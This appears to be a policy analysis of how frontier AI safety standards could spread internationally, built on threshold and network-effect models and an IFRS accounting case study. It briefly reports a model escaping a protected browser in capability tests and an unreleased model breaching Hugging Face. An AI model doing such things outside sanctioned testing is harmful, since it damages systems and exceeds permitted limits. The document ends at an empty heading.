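# Network effects and the international adoption of frontier AI safety standards

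## Frontier AI safety standards and what it means for a country to adopt one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI safety standard is a shared, written specification of how developers should assess, reduce or report the risks of those models. Some are voluntary and some are legally binding. Companies, governments and technical bodies have so far written them largely separately. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine AI companies pledged on 9 November 2026 to build a common framework.

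Nine countries is a small number, and neither the United States nor China is among them. Will each country that adopts a standard make the next more likely to adopt it? Why do some countries adopt early, and others late or never? Do the gains go to early adopters, to countries whose companies sell AI abroad, or to countries whose rules others copy? Countries have been adopting AI standards for only a few years, so some of the evidence has to come from older standards in other fields. None of this evidence is of much use without a fixed definition of "adopting a standard," because people use the phrase for anything from a president signing a document to a government issuing a fine.

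The definition of frontier AI is relative, so the set of models it covers changes with each major release. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) uses an older definition that adds a danger criterion, covering highly capable models that "could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A two-year-old model may no longer count as frontier under the relative definition but still be dangerous.

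### One requirement, from test to response

A standard is more specific than a principle. In September 2026 a group of world leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026), but an engineer could not test a model against that sentence. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues that abstract principles give developers little guidance in practice, whereas a standard describes an agreed way of doing something.

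A requirement to test a model before release for the help it could give with cyberattacks is usable only if it specifies a test method, a threshold and a response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such systems given only a broad goal. The framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach High. For those that reach Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and a halt to further development until OpenAI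 has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied these thresholds to a new model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score on published flaws may only mean that the training data included the answers, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

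OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. In a test of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026).

All these figures come from OpenAI, which wrote the thresholds, chose the tests, judged the results and decided which safeguards were enough. By mid-August it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A specification that one company can write, apply and amend by itself is not yet a shared standard, however careful the testing.

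Other developers set their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three leading companies as they stood in July. OpenAI's depended on what a model could do, while Google DeepMind's single threshold depended on the harm that would result. Anthropic had none because it had dropped the category from its policy in February. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's, and neither of the other two companies had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

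Anterola and colleagues propose to translate all such thresholds into one unit, the expected harm per year. For each route of attack,

*expected harm* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. An assessor works this out with and without the AI model; the difference, added up over all routes, is the harm that the model contributes. A further multiplier reflects the manner of release. It is 1 for public access over the internet, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter it.

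The paper's inputs are rightly presented as illustrations. It puts worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Two governments could agree on the formula but set very different limits because they started from different baselines.

### Kinds of standard and their authors

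OpenAI's framework combines elements that standards bodies usually put in separate standards. An *evaluation standard* sets out how to test a model and report the results so that others can compare them. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) say the results should be true of the model under test, carry over to real use, and be reproducible by a second team, and that other institutions should be able to run the test on their own equipment. In practice this means rules on sample size, on leakage of test questions into training data (the worry with ExploitBench), and on how hard testers must try to bring out what a model can do. Meta, for example, tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but did not allow for users who strip out the safeguards, which is cheap to do. Paskov and colleagues found no standards for such evaluations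 in 2024. Two years later, the signatories in Paris were still promising to establish common standards.

A *risk-management standard* applies more to how a developer runs its organisation than to individual tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts the usual steps from a general ISO standard: plan, identify the risks, analyse them, judge whether they are acceptable, and mitigate them. Company frameworks only partly resemble this process. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power, and there are no standardised external audits.

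*Reporting rules* specify what a developer must disclose, to whom and how soon. OpenAI called for common incident-reporting protocols in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026. These could include shared severity levels and reporting thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

Most standards are voluntary, as Fort notes, but they can become binding once legislators cite them in law. The EU AI Act obliges developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and leaves much of the method for others to work out. Laws can also set different thresholds from those companies use. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion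 dollars in damage. "Severe harm" in OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wants its proposed international standards kept separate from law, and NDTV Profit reports that they would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements. As a company that faces regulation, OpenAI has an obvious interest in that position, but the distinction between standards and law is sound.

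The organisations that write these documents differ in speed and standing. ISO and IEC, two private international organisations in which national delegations vote as equals, share an AI subcommittee that has published terminology and guidance on risk management. The subcommittee works slowly, typically revises a standard every five years, and keeps most of its texts behind a paywall. In Europe, the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to support the AI Act. The American government's standards agency, NIST, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework. Several countries have founded government AI safety institutes since 2023 to build and run tests; the British one publishes Inspect, software that anyone can use to evaluate a model. Companies write their own frameworks, and Mueller and Yoo point out that a single firm's design can become a standard simply through market adoption,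 as Nvidia's CUDA software for AI chips did.

Fort compared three groups of countries that might write standards together. She rated a group of like-minded states with AI institutes high on expertise and responsiveness but low on legitimacy, and gave a globally inclusive group the opposite ratings. These are one author's judgements and nobody has measured them, but they suggest a problem for adoption, because the countries best placed to write a good standard quickly may be too few for other countries to regard it as theirs.

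### Four levels of adoption

A country can adopt a standard at four levels. It *endorses* the standard when its government signs or publicly supports it. It *uses* the standard when its agencies apply it in guidance or their own testing. It *requires* the standard when a law obliges developers to follow it, and it *enforces* the standard when an authority checks compliance and acts on breaches.

The number of countries that have adopted a requirement to evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities depends heavily on the level of adoption. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed a non-binding call for mandatory testing before deployment. One was the President of the European Commission, which leaves at most 21 countries. The nearest available count of countries using such evaluations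 is Fort's August 2024 list, which has five countries with AI safety institutes (Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada) and the EU's AI Office, which resembles one. That count is generous, since an institute may exist for some time before it tests anything. In 2024, Paskov and colleagues knew of only one jurisdiction that required evaluation by law, the EU, and it was not yet enforcing the requirement. The AI Office had powers to demand information, order a model off the market and impose fines, but had not yet decided how the evaluations should work.

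These figures come from different dates, so they can't establish a trend. They show how much the number of adopters can depend on which level of adoption is counted. It also depends on how the EU is counted. If the EU counts as 27 countries, more countries require evaluation than endorsed it in September.

A country can test models or be subject to an evaluation requirement before it endorses an international text, or without endorsing one. Britain has an institute that tests models, and the EU's evaluation requirement applies in France, yet neither country signed the September call. Both signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. The United States also has an institute but signed neither text.

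A network effect occurs when one country's adoption of a standard raises its value to other countries. A joint statement adds about twenty endorsements in a day, and a single EU law adds 27 countries at once. Neither jump is evidence that one country's adoption attracted another, though either would look like rapid spread on a graph.

Companies can also endorse a commitment without carrying it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) names six developers, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised to publish a safety framework but had not done so.

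### Countries that host developers and countries that use their models

Few countries have a company that trains frontier models. Training takes enormous clusters of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, investors who will pay for both well before any return, and researchers with scarce experience. Each of these tends to gather where the others already are, mainly in the United States and, some way behind, in China. Most other countries are user states, whose firms, public services and citizens use foreign models over the internet or download those with published weights. France and Canada fall somewhere in between, since they have Mistral AI and Cohere respectively but still rely heavily on American models.

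A developer state can apply a standard throughout a model's life. It can send inspectors during training, require safeguards before release, or stop the work. It also bears the most visible burden, because the standard delays its own companies while foreign competitors continue.

User states have no training runs to inspect, so they come in later, and harm can begin before a model is on sale. Axios reported that the system that breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unreleased OpenAI model. A user state can make test results a condition of sale or of public purchasing, write the standard into guidance for its banks and hospitals, or accept another government's evaluations. Some of this requires expertise that many countries lack. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards* cites the uneven spread of frontier development and expertise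 as a complication for any common effort, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports the company's claim that global standards would help with uneven technical capacity. The September call included a request that all regions have access to "trusted evaluation". That access may be more valuable to Sierra Leone, which signed in Paris, than any power over developers.

A condition of sale works only if the developer would rather comply than leave the market. A small country acting alone gives the developer little reason to comply. Thirty countries would be harder to ignore if they all required the same test.

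## How one country's adoption can change another's decision

Once thirty countries require the same safety test, developers have probably run it, and a small country that joins them can ask for the results at little extra cost. Its decision depends partly on the test and partly on who else uses it, and a simple inequality separates the two. A country adopts when

*a* + *b* × *w* − *c* > 0

Here *a* is the stand-alone benefit, which the country gains from the standard even if no other country adopts it. The cost, *c*, covers staff, testing and any business its companies lose. The variable *w* is the share of the country's relevant partners that have already adopted the standard, from 0 to 1, and *b* is the value the country puts on matching all of them. All four values differ by country.

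The inequality adapts one that economists use for telephones, computers and other goods that become more useful as more people own compatible ones. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, gave a buyer's net benefit as *r* + *v*(*y*) − *p*, where *r* is the buyer's basic willingness to pay, *v*(*y*) the extra value of a network with *y* users, and *p* the price. Their buyers differ in *r* but all value the network equally, and each new user adds less value than the one before. Countries plainly differ in *b* too, since an AI exporter has more use for a widely accepted test than a country that sells no AI. The straight line *b* × *w* is a simplification that makes the tipping point easy to find. When *b* is positive, a country adopts once *w* exceeds

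*w*\* = (*c* − *a*) / *b*

A country with *a* = 2, *c* = 5 and *b* = 10, in arbitrary units, adopts once more than 30% of its partners have. If a foreign institute lends it testers and its cost falls to 4, the threshold falls to 20%. When a country's stand-alone benefit exceeds its cost, the threshold is negative and the country adopts alone. A country never adopts if its cost is at least *a* + *b*, even when all its partners have adopted.

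A late adopter may therefore care about safety as much as an early one. Two countries with the same *a* can adopt years apart because one faces higher costs or its partners adopt later.

The share *w* should count only partners whose level of adoption produces the benefit in question. A government that wants to reuse foreign test results gains nothing from a partner that has only signed a declaration.

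### A chain of ten countries

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to countries.

In an example with ten countries of equal weight, A to J, each country has nine partners. *b* is 9 for all of them, so each partner's adoption adds exactly 1 to a country's benefit. A's stand-alone benefit exceeds its cost by 0.5, so A adopts without any prior adopters. B's cost exceeds its stand-alone benefit by 0.5, C's by 1.5, and so on up to 8.5 for J. B therefore needs one prior adopter, C needs two and J needs nine. A's adoption adds 1 to B's benefit, which is more than B's shortfall of 0.5, so B adopts. C then gains 2 against a shortfall of 1.5, so it adopts too. The remaining countries adopt in turn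 for the same reason, until all ten have adopted.

If B's cost rises by 1, B needs two prior adopters instead of one. A adopts as before. B and C each have a benefit of 1, which is less than their gap of 1.5, so they wait, and every country after them needs at least three prior adopters. Adoption stops at one country, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Granovetter made the same change to a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, and the riot shrank from 100 people to one. He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, though the two crowds were almost identical. He concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what the group ends up doing. Similarly, when only one country has adopted a standard, several others may be close to joining.

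*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a chain to reach everyone in a group of *N*. For every number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1, more than *L* members must have a threshold of *L* or less. The altered example fails at *L* = 1, because only A has a threshold of 1 or less.

They also found that real groups may be less fragile than this. When they let people occasionally act before reaching their threshold, or hold back after passing it, small gaps mattered much less to the outcome. Similarly, an unexpected election result or an enthusiastic minister could lead B to adopt before it reaches its threshold. But chance had a larger effect in larger groups, and few countries have much influence in frontier AI, so it may matter less there.

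So far every partner has counted equally. Now suppose that A counts three times as much as any other country, perhaps because it buys most of the AI services that the others sell. Each of the others then has partners with a total weight of 11. B still has its higher cost. When A adopts, *w* rises to 3/11 for the others, which is worth about 2.45. That is enough for B and C to adopt, and the chain then continues through J.

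If J, the most reluctant country, has the triple weight instead and B's cost returns to its original level, the chain that first reached all ten countries stops at three. A, B and C together give D a benefit of about 2.45, just short of its gap of 2.5. When A had the triple weight, one adopter was enough to bring in the other nine.

Countries can also give the same adopter different weights. Granovetter describes a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. If he weighted everyone equally, he would stay out. But he knows 20 of the people there, 15 of them rioters, and he counts each friend twice. His count is 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins. Likewise, the same number of adopters worldwide can put one country over its threshold and leave another below it.

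For frontier AI, the United States is the obvious candidate for a country J with a large weight, since it hosts most of the developers and joined neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration. If most governments give it a large weight, signatures from many smaller countries may lead few others to adopt. This is inferred from the models' arithmetic; they do not estimate *b* or the weights for any AI standard.

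### Benefits that only adopters receive

Not every advantage of widespread adoption belongs in *b*. Suppose that, as *w* rises, adopters gain *m* × *w* from matching their partners, and everyone gains *g* × *w* from safer AI. A country that stays out may also gain *u* × *w* in business taken from rivals that have to follow the rule. The two options are then worth

adopting: *a* − *c* + *m* × *w* + *g* × *w*

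staying out: *g* × *w* + *u* × *w*

Subtracting one from the other gives *a* − *c* + (*m* − *u*) × *w*. So *b* equals *m* − *u*, and the shared safety benefit, *g*, cancels out.

Mutual recognition of test results is the clearest case of *m*. If one country accepts another's test results or certificates, a developer can test a model once and sell it in both. Like the telephone in Katz and Shapiro's example, recognition is useful only if others take part. A single compliance process saves money in the same way, because a company can prepare one report for thirty regulators. Countries whose companies sell AI abroad gain most from both.

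Shared tools are a weaker case. Katz and Shapiro note that computer buyers care how many others buy similar machines, because a larger group attracts more software. A widely used test method should likewise attract better software, more auditors and more trained staff. But a country can use some of these, such as Britain's Inspect software, without adopting any standard. Only benefits that non-adopters don't get, such as results that other regulators can compare directly with their own, count towards *b*.

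Fear of being undercut affects both *m* and *u*. A government that regulates alone may lose business to countries that don't, and this worry eases as rivals adopt the same rule. But each adoption also gives a country that stays out another cautious rival to undercut. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a similar contest between AI companies. A company that skips precautions usually reaches the market first, but risks a disaster. If that risk is high enough, all companies choose safety, and if it is low enough, none do. In between, the industry can remain either entirely careful or entirely careless, because each company does best by doing what its rivals do.

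Rivals' adoption would change the decision only in that middle range. Governments answer to voters as well as to companies, so the model applies to them only by analogy. Still, it suggests that "we will regulate if they do" is not always a sincere offer, because a government that would gain a lot from undercutting its rivals may prefer to stay out even after they have adopted.

### Safety that everyone enjoys

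If twenty countries make developers test a model before a worldwide release, a twenty-first country is safer too. It gets this benefit whether or not it adopts the same rule, so the benefit gives it no reason to adopt. A country is free riding if it benefits from the safety that other countries' rules produce without taking on the burden of its own.

Free riding can make adoption less attractive as more countries adopt. Barrett describes a similar effect for pollution in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. If each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last, a country's own pollution does less harm as others clean up, so that country has less reason to clean up. Testing may work similarly, since one more country's tests find fewer new problems once twenty others have tested the same model.

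Suppose adoption costs 2, and its stand-alone benefit falls steadily from 4 to 1 as *w*, the share of countries that have adopted, rises from 0 to 1. If matching partners adds no benefit, the net benefit is 2 − 3*w*, so countries adopt until about two-thirds of them have done so, and the rest stay out. If matching adds a benefit of 4*w*, the net benefit is 2 + *w*, and every country adopts.

No world government can force countries to join a treaty or stay in it, so economists look for agreements that enforce themselves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the usual test, which is that an agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In these models, members do more as their number grows, so a country that joins gets some extra effort from the others and loses it if it leaves.

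That reward is usually too small to hold many countries. According to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, a stable treaty in the basic model has no more than three signatories, though it can have significantly more if the countries also trade. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two different models and found that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing treaties achieve little more than no treaty would. These are models of pollution, so the exact limit of three shouldn't be expected to hold for an AI treaty, but they suggest that worldwide safety is a weak reason for any one country to join.

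Countries can still free ride on a treaty that all of them have signed. Barrett points out that countries negotiating by consensus may all join but promise too little, because a stricter text would drive some of them away. Many endorsements may therefore mean only that the text requires very little.

A shared danger can give countries a reason to cooperate instead of free riding. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* considers a case where warming beyond a known level causes catastrophe, and the world can stay below that level only if several large emitters act. Each of them then has a reason to cut emissions, provided it is confident that enough others will. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, countries are again tempted to free ride. Frontier AI looks closer to the uncertain case, since no government can say how many untested models it would take to cause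 a catastrophe.

Negotiators can try to change the incentives by adding benefits that only members receive. Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested this idea in the laboratory. Groups could choose between an ordinary free-riding problem and a "tipping" game, in which each player wants to contribute as long as enough others do. The best possible outcome was better in the free-riding game, but self-interested players could not sustain it. Groups that eventually chose the tipping game did better than those that never did, yet many kept choosing the free-riding game. For an AI standard, mutual recognition or restrictions on trade with outsiders could supply the members-only benefit.

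### Critical mass, lock-in and rival standards

A critical mass is a set of adopters large enough that further countries adopt without extra inducement. In the stalled version of the ten-country example, with equal weights, any two countries are enough. An offer to B worth slightly more than 0.5 would restart the chain, and the payments could stop once C had joined, because B would then have the two partners it needs. If A has triple weight, A alone is a critical mass.

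Expectations about who will join matter as much as existing membership. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers must choose before they know how large each network will be, and in equilibrium their expectations prove correct. The same market can have several such equilibria. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. Similarly, governments that expect a standard to fail may not adopt it, which can cause it to fail.

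*Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts two approaches to this problem. The economist Thomas Schelling looked for every outcome at which a group could settle, while Granovetter asked where it would settle if it started with no adopters. New AI standards start with few or no adopters. Macy and Evtushenko give the example of a group in which everyone has a threshold of one, meaning that each member will act once one other has. Nobody acts, even though all are eager, because nobody will go first. Governments in that position could solve the problem by signing on the same day, if they believed one another's promises.

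The forces that help a good standard spread can also keep a bad one in place. Suppose all ten countries use an old test, and a new one appears with a stand-alone benefit 2 units higher. Matching all partners is still worth 9, and switching is free. The first country to switch gains 2 and loses 9. If a share *s* of its partners has already moved, a country compares 2 + 9*s* from switching with 9(1 − *s*) from staying, so it moves only when *s* is above 7/18, or about 39%. With nine partners, it waits until four have moved, even though every country would be better off if all ten moved together.

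Whether countries get stuck with an inferior standard depends on what they know about each other. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) found that identical firms with complete information would not stay trapped in one, but firms unsure of one another's preferences could. This is a serious risk for AI tests, which quickly become outdated. A standard built around ExploitBench could not measure any improvement beyond GPT-6 Astra, and ISO and IEC are slow to revise their standards. A forum where governments can tell each other they are ready to switch is therefore useful even after they have all adopted a standard.

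Countries may also divide between rival standards. Each country then considers how many of its own partners use each standard, and one that trades mostly within one group has little reason to switch. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with others, even when compatibility would benefit society as a whole, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. In a survey of later work, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often. A country whose standard already has many followers could resist a common standard for similar reasons.

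Katz and Shapiro distinguish two ways to connect rival networks. The firms can agree on a joint standard, which any of them can veto, or one firm can build an adapter. Honeywell did the latter in the 1960s, with a program that let its computers run software made for IBM machines. An adapter for AI standards might be a published method for converting one country's test results into another's terms. The method could be based on the common unit of expected harm that Anterola and colleagues propose. The comparison is limited because Honeywell could build its adapter on its own, whereas no government can make another accept its certificates.

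### Other explanations for a rising count

Suppose ten countries adopt a standard over five years, with running totals of 1, 3, 7, 9 and 10. On a graph the line rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off in a rough S. People often read that shape as a sign that adoption is spreading from country to country.

A network effect could produce these totals if one country needs no prior adopters, two need one, four need three, two need seven, and one needs nine. Ten governments that ignore each other could also produce them. If *b* is zero and the cost falls by the same amount each year as testing tools improve, the standard could become worthwhile for one country in the first year, two in the second, four in the third, two in the fourth and one in the fifth. In that case, the graph is S-shaped only because most countries' stand-alone benefits lie near the middle of the range.

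Several other explanations can fit the same curve.

| Explanation | Why a country adopts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Network effect | Partners' adoption makes the standard more valuable to it | It adopts sooner than a similar country whose partners have not adopted |
| Common shock | An event, such as a serious AI incident, raises *a* in many countries at once | Adoptions follow the event, whatever each country's partners have done |
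| Learning | Others' experience shows that the standard works better or costs less than expected | Officials cite foreign results, and adoption follows successes more than failures |
| Imitation | The government wants to resemble countries it admires | It copies a foreign text even where it has little trade or testing to align |
| Coercion | A stronger state or bloc attaches a penalty or a payment | Adoption follows the threat or offer |
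| Shared traits | Similar countries have similar benefits and costs | Wealth or the size of the AI industry predicts the timing, and partners' choices add nothing |

One country can also influence another through learning and imitation. Katz and Shapiro mention related effects, such as popularity as a sign of quality, in a footnote on subtler sources of network benefits. It is useful here to separate learning and imitation from network effects because they call for different policies. A government that wants others to learn from its standard should publish its results, but to create a network effect it has to accept other countries' results.

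Several of these explanations usually operate together. Countries tend to trade with others like themselves, so shared traits can look like influence between partners. A researcher therefore has to compare, within the same year, similar countries whose partners have adopted to different degrees. A regression on the spread of accounting standards was meant to make this comparison.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) looked for signs of diffusion in the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. Among other tests, Das and Guha checked whether registers created within two years of each other had more similar fields than registers created further apart. They found no significant convergence. They note that even a positive result could have come from governments facing the same administrative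 problems. Identifying a mechanism would require evidence of ties between adopters, such as borrowed templates, technical assistance or shared professional networks. Although these registers are not frontier safety standards, claims about the spread of such standards need the same kind of evidence.

Withdrawals could tell us more than new adoptions about why governments adopted a safety standard. Granovetter describes a reverse bandwagon, in which some people leave a riot and others follow because the crowd has shrunk. If a large country dropped a standard, governments that had adopted it mainly to match that country would have a reason to drop it too, while those that had adopted it because of an accident, or because they had learned that it worked, would not.

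## Accounting standards, 2003–2008: a direct test of network effects among countries

In the 2000s dozens of countries adopted the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which set out how companies calculate their profits, assets and debts. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, has written the standards since 2001. Countries adopted them in different years and to different degrees, so researchers could test whether countries follow their trading partners.

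The choice of accounting rules can determine whether a company reports a profit or a loss. De George, Li and Shivakumar (2016), in *A review of the IFRS adoption literature*, give the example of Vodafone, which disclosed a net profit of £6.5 billion for its 2005 financial year under IFRS and a net loss of £6.9 billion under British rules. Most of the difference came from the treatment of goodwill (roughly, what a buyer pays for a company beyond the value of its assets).

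### Why governments gave up their own rules

National accounting rules developed alongside each country's courts, taxes and banks. As De George and colleagues describe, Italian companies are often family-owned and borrow from banks, so their accounts mainly serve creditors, while British companies raise money on the stock market, so their accounts mainly serve investors. A country that adopts IFRS gets rules that suit its own institutions less well, but foreign investors, and foreign suppliers deciding whether to sell on credit, can read its companies' accounts more easily.

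The EU decided in 2002 to require IFRS for most listed companies from 2005. The stated aims were transparency and comparability, but the EU also had a political motive. Becker, Bischof and Daske (2021) report in *IFRS* that a growing number of European companies had begun to use American rules, and the EU wanted to keep those rules from becoming the world standard. Its member states would not hand authority over accounting to the United States, and there was little support for a European standard-setter, so IFRS was the only option left. Poorer countries had another reason to adopt, because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund made international accounting standards a condition of financial aid.

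A government choosing between its own AI test and a common one faces a similar trade-off. A national test can fit the country's laws and language, but foreign regulators are more likely to accept results from a common test. In the threshold model, local fit affects the stand-alone benefit *a*, and foreign acceptance affects *b*, the value of matching partners. The main difference from accounting is that every country gains when others make AI safer, whereas a country gains little from comparable accounts unless its own companies produce them. Free riding should therefore be less of a problem in accounting, and network effects should be easier to find there.

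### How the test worked

*Network Effects in Countries' Adoption of IFRS* (Ramanna and Sletten, 2013) tested whether a country moved towards IFRS as more of its trading partners adopted it. The study recorded the IFRS status of 92 jurisdictions in each year from 2003 to 2008. It counted the EU's 27 members, Norway and Iceland as one jurisdiction because they had made a joint decision. Counting them separately would have made that decision look like 29 countries following each other.

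Each jurisdiction received a score for each year:

- 1 if it had no IFRS activity;
- 2 if it was reconciling its own rules with IFRS, allowed companies to use IFRS, or required it for some listed companies;
- 3 if it required IFRS for all listed companies.

Between 2003 and 2008, the number of jurisdictions scoring 1 fell from 61 to 30. The number scoring 2 rose from 13 to 30, and the number scoring 3 from 18 to 32. The scores reflect the written rules, not their enforcement. According to the World Bank, weak enforcement was a key challenge in nearly every emerging market moving to IFRS.

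Ramanna and Sletten then measured how much each country stood to gain from its partners' adoption:

*network value* = *trade with full adopters* / *GDP*

A country with a GDP of 100 and trade of 12 with full adopters has a network value of 0.12. If another partner, with which it has trade of 8, adopts IFRS, the network value rises to 0.20, although the country's trade hasn't changed.

Trade can also change because a country is about to adopt the standards. In the few cases where Ramanna and Sletten could date the decision to adopt, countries took two years on average to put it into effect, so their measure uses trade figures from three years earlier. The "raw" version uses those figures unchanged, and the "predicted" version uses them to forecast current trade.

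The main regression, slightly simplified, was

*score* = *β* × *network* + *γ* × *network* × *q* + *country effect* + *year effect* + *controls*

where *q* runs from 1 for the smallest quarter of economies to 4 for the largest. A positive *β* means that countries move towards IFRS as their network value rises, and a negative *γ* means that larger economies respond less.

The country effect gives every country its own baseline, so the regression compares each country with itself over time. Legal tradition, language and anything else that stayed the same from 2003 to 2008 can't produce the result. The year effect removes whatever affected all countries equally in a given year, such as a worldwide trend towards common standards. The regression therefore tests whether countries whose network value rose more than average also moved further than average towards IFRS.

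These two effects don't rule out every rival explanation, because some changes affect one country and not another. For example, a new government that wants closer ties with the rest of the world might both sign trade deals and adopt IFRS. To address this, Ramanna and Sletten replaced the country effects with a separate effect for each head of government, so that they compared years under the same leader. They also controlled for the rule of law, internet use, trade with countries that had not adopted IFRS, the presence of three large audit firms, and whether the World Bank had published a report on the country's standards.

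### Small economies responded most

Network value had a positive and statistically significant effect in the main regressions. To show its size, Ramanna and Sletten calculated how far a country would move on the adoption scale if its network value rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The table gives this change as a share of one full step, such as from no activity to partial adoption.

| Measure of trade | Effects and controls included | Smallest quarter of economies | Average size | Largest quarter |
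|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Country effects only | 46% | 25% | 5% |
| Predicted | Year and government effects, all controls | 36% | 15% | −7% |
| Raw | Country effects only | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Raw | Year and government effects, all controls | 17% | 7% | −3% |

The figures in the first row come from estimates of 11.895 for *β* and −2.744 for *γ*. For the smallest economies, one unit of network value therefore adds 11.895 − 2.744, or about 9.15, to the score. Network value rises by about 0.05 units from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which adds 0.46 to the score. For the largest economies, one unit adds only 0.92, so the same rise adds 0.05.

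Ramanna and Sletten report the 46% and 5% in their introduction, but the regression behind them leaves out year effects. The 36% in the second row is a better guide because it excludes worldwide trends. The regression assumes that the effect shrinks by the same amount from each quarter to the next. A straight line like this can fall below zero even if the true effect doesn't, so the −7% does not show that large economies were put off by their partners' adoption.

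They attribute the difference to bargaining power. A large market attracts foreign trade and capital whatever accounting rules it uses, while a small one has more to lose if foreigners can't easily understand its accounts. In 2006 the head of Ghana's accountancy body said that Ghana had to "join the bandwagon". Smaller economies also tend to have weaker auditors and courts, so the countries most responsive to network value may have been among the least able to apply the standards well.

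### One very large adopter

Much of the change in network value came from the EU's adoption of IFRS. For the average country with no IFRS activity, raw trade with full adopters rose from 1.7% of GDP in 2005 to 26% in 2006, the first year the EU counted as an existing adopter. With year effects included, the regression largely tests whether countries that traded heavily with Europe moved further toward IFRS after that date than countries that didn't.

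When Ramanna and Sletten repeated the test excluding trade with Europe, the predicted measure was significant only at the 10% level and the raw measure was not significant. They therefore advise caution about calling adoption self-reinforcing. There is fairly good evidence that one huge adopter drew in others, but much less evidence that each smaller adopter then drew in the next. This pattern is closer to the version of the ten-country example in which country A has triple weight than to the one in which every country counts equally.

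Explanations specific to Europe also remain possible. A country that trades heavily with the EU may also receive European advice or hope for closer political ties with it, and either could have become more important after 2005.

The timing of the data could hide part of the effect, too. The EU announced its decision in 2002, but the study includes its trade in other countries' network values only from 2006. South Africa, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Zambia moved to full adoption in 2005. If any of them did so because Europe was about to, the study counts it as having adopted while the network was still small. Governments can respond to a promised adoption as well as an actual one, as buyers do in Katz and Shapiro's model.

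Two other statistical methods gave weaker support. One estimated how soon a country would adopt, and the other compared the chances of no, partial and full adoption without assuming that the steps were equal. In both, full adoption was more likely when the predicted measure was higher, but the raw measure had no clear effect. Large economies responded less under the first method, though only for full adoption, and this result did not appear under the second. Neither method could include country effects, so both compared different countries, which may explain the weaker support.

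### Challenges and later studies

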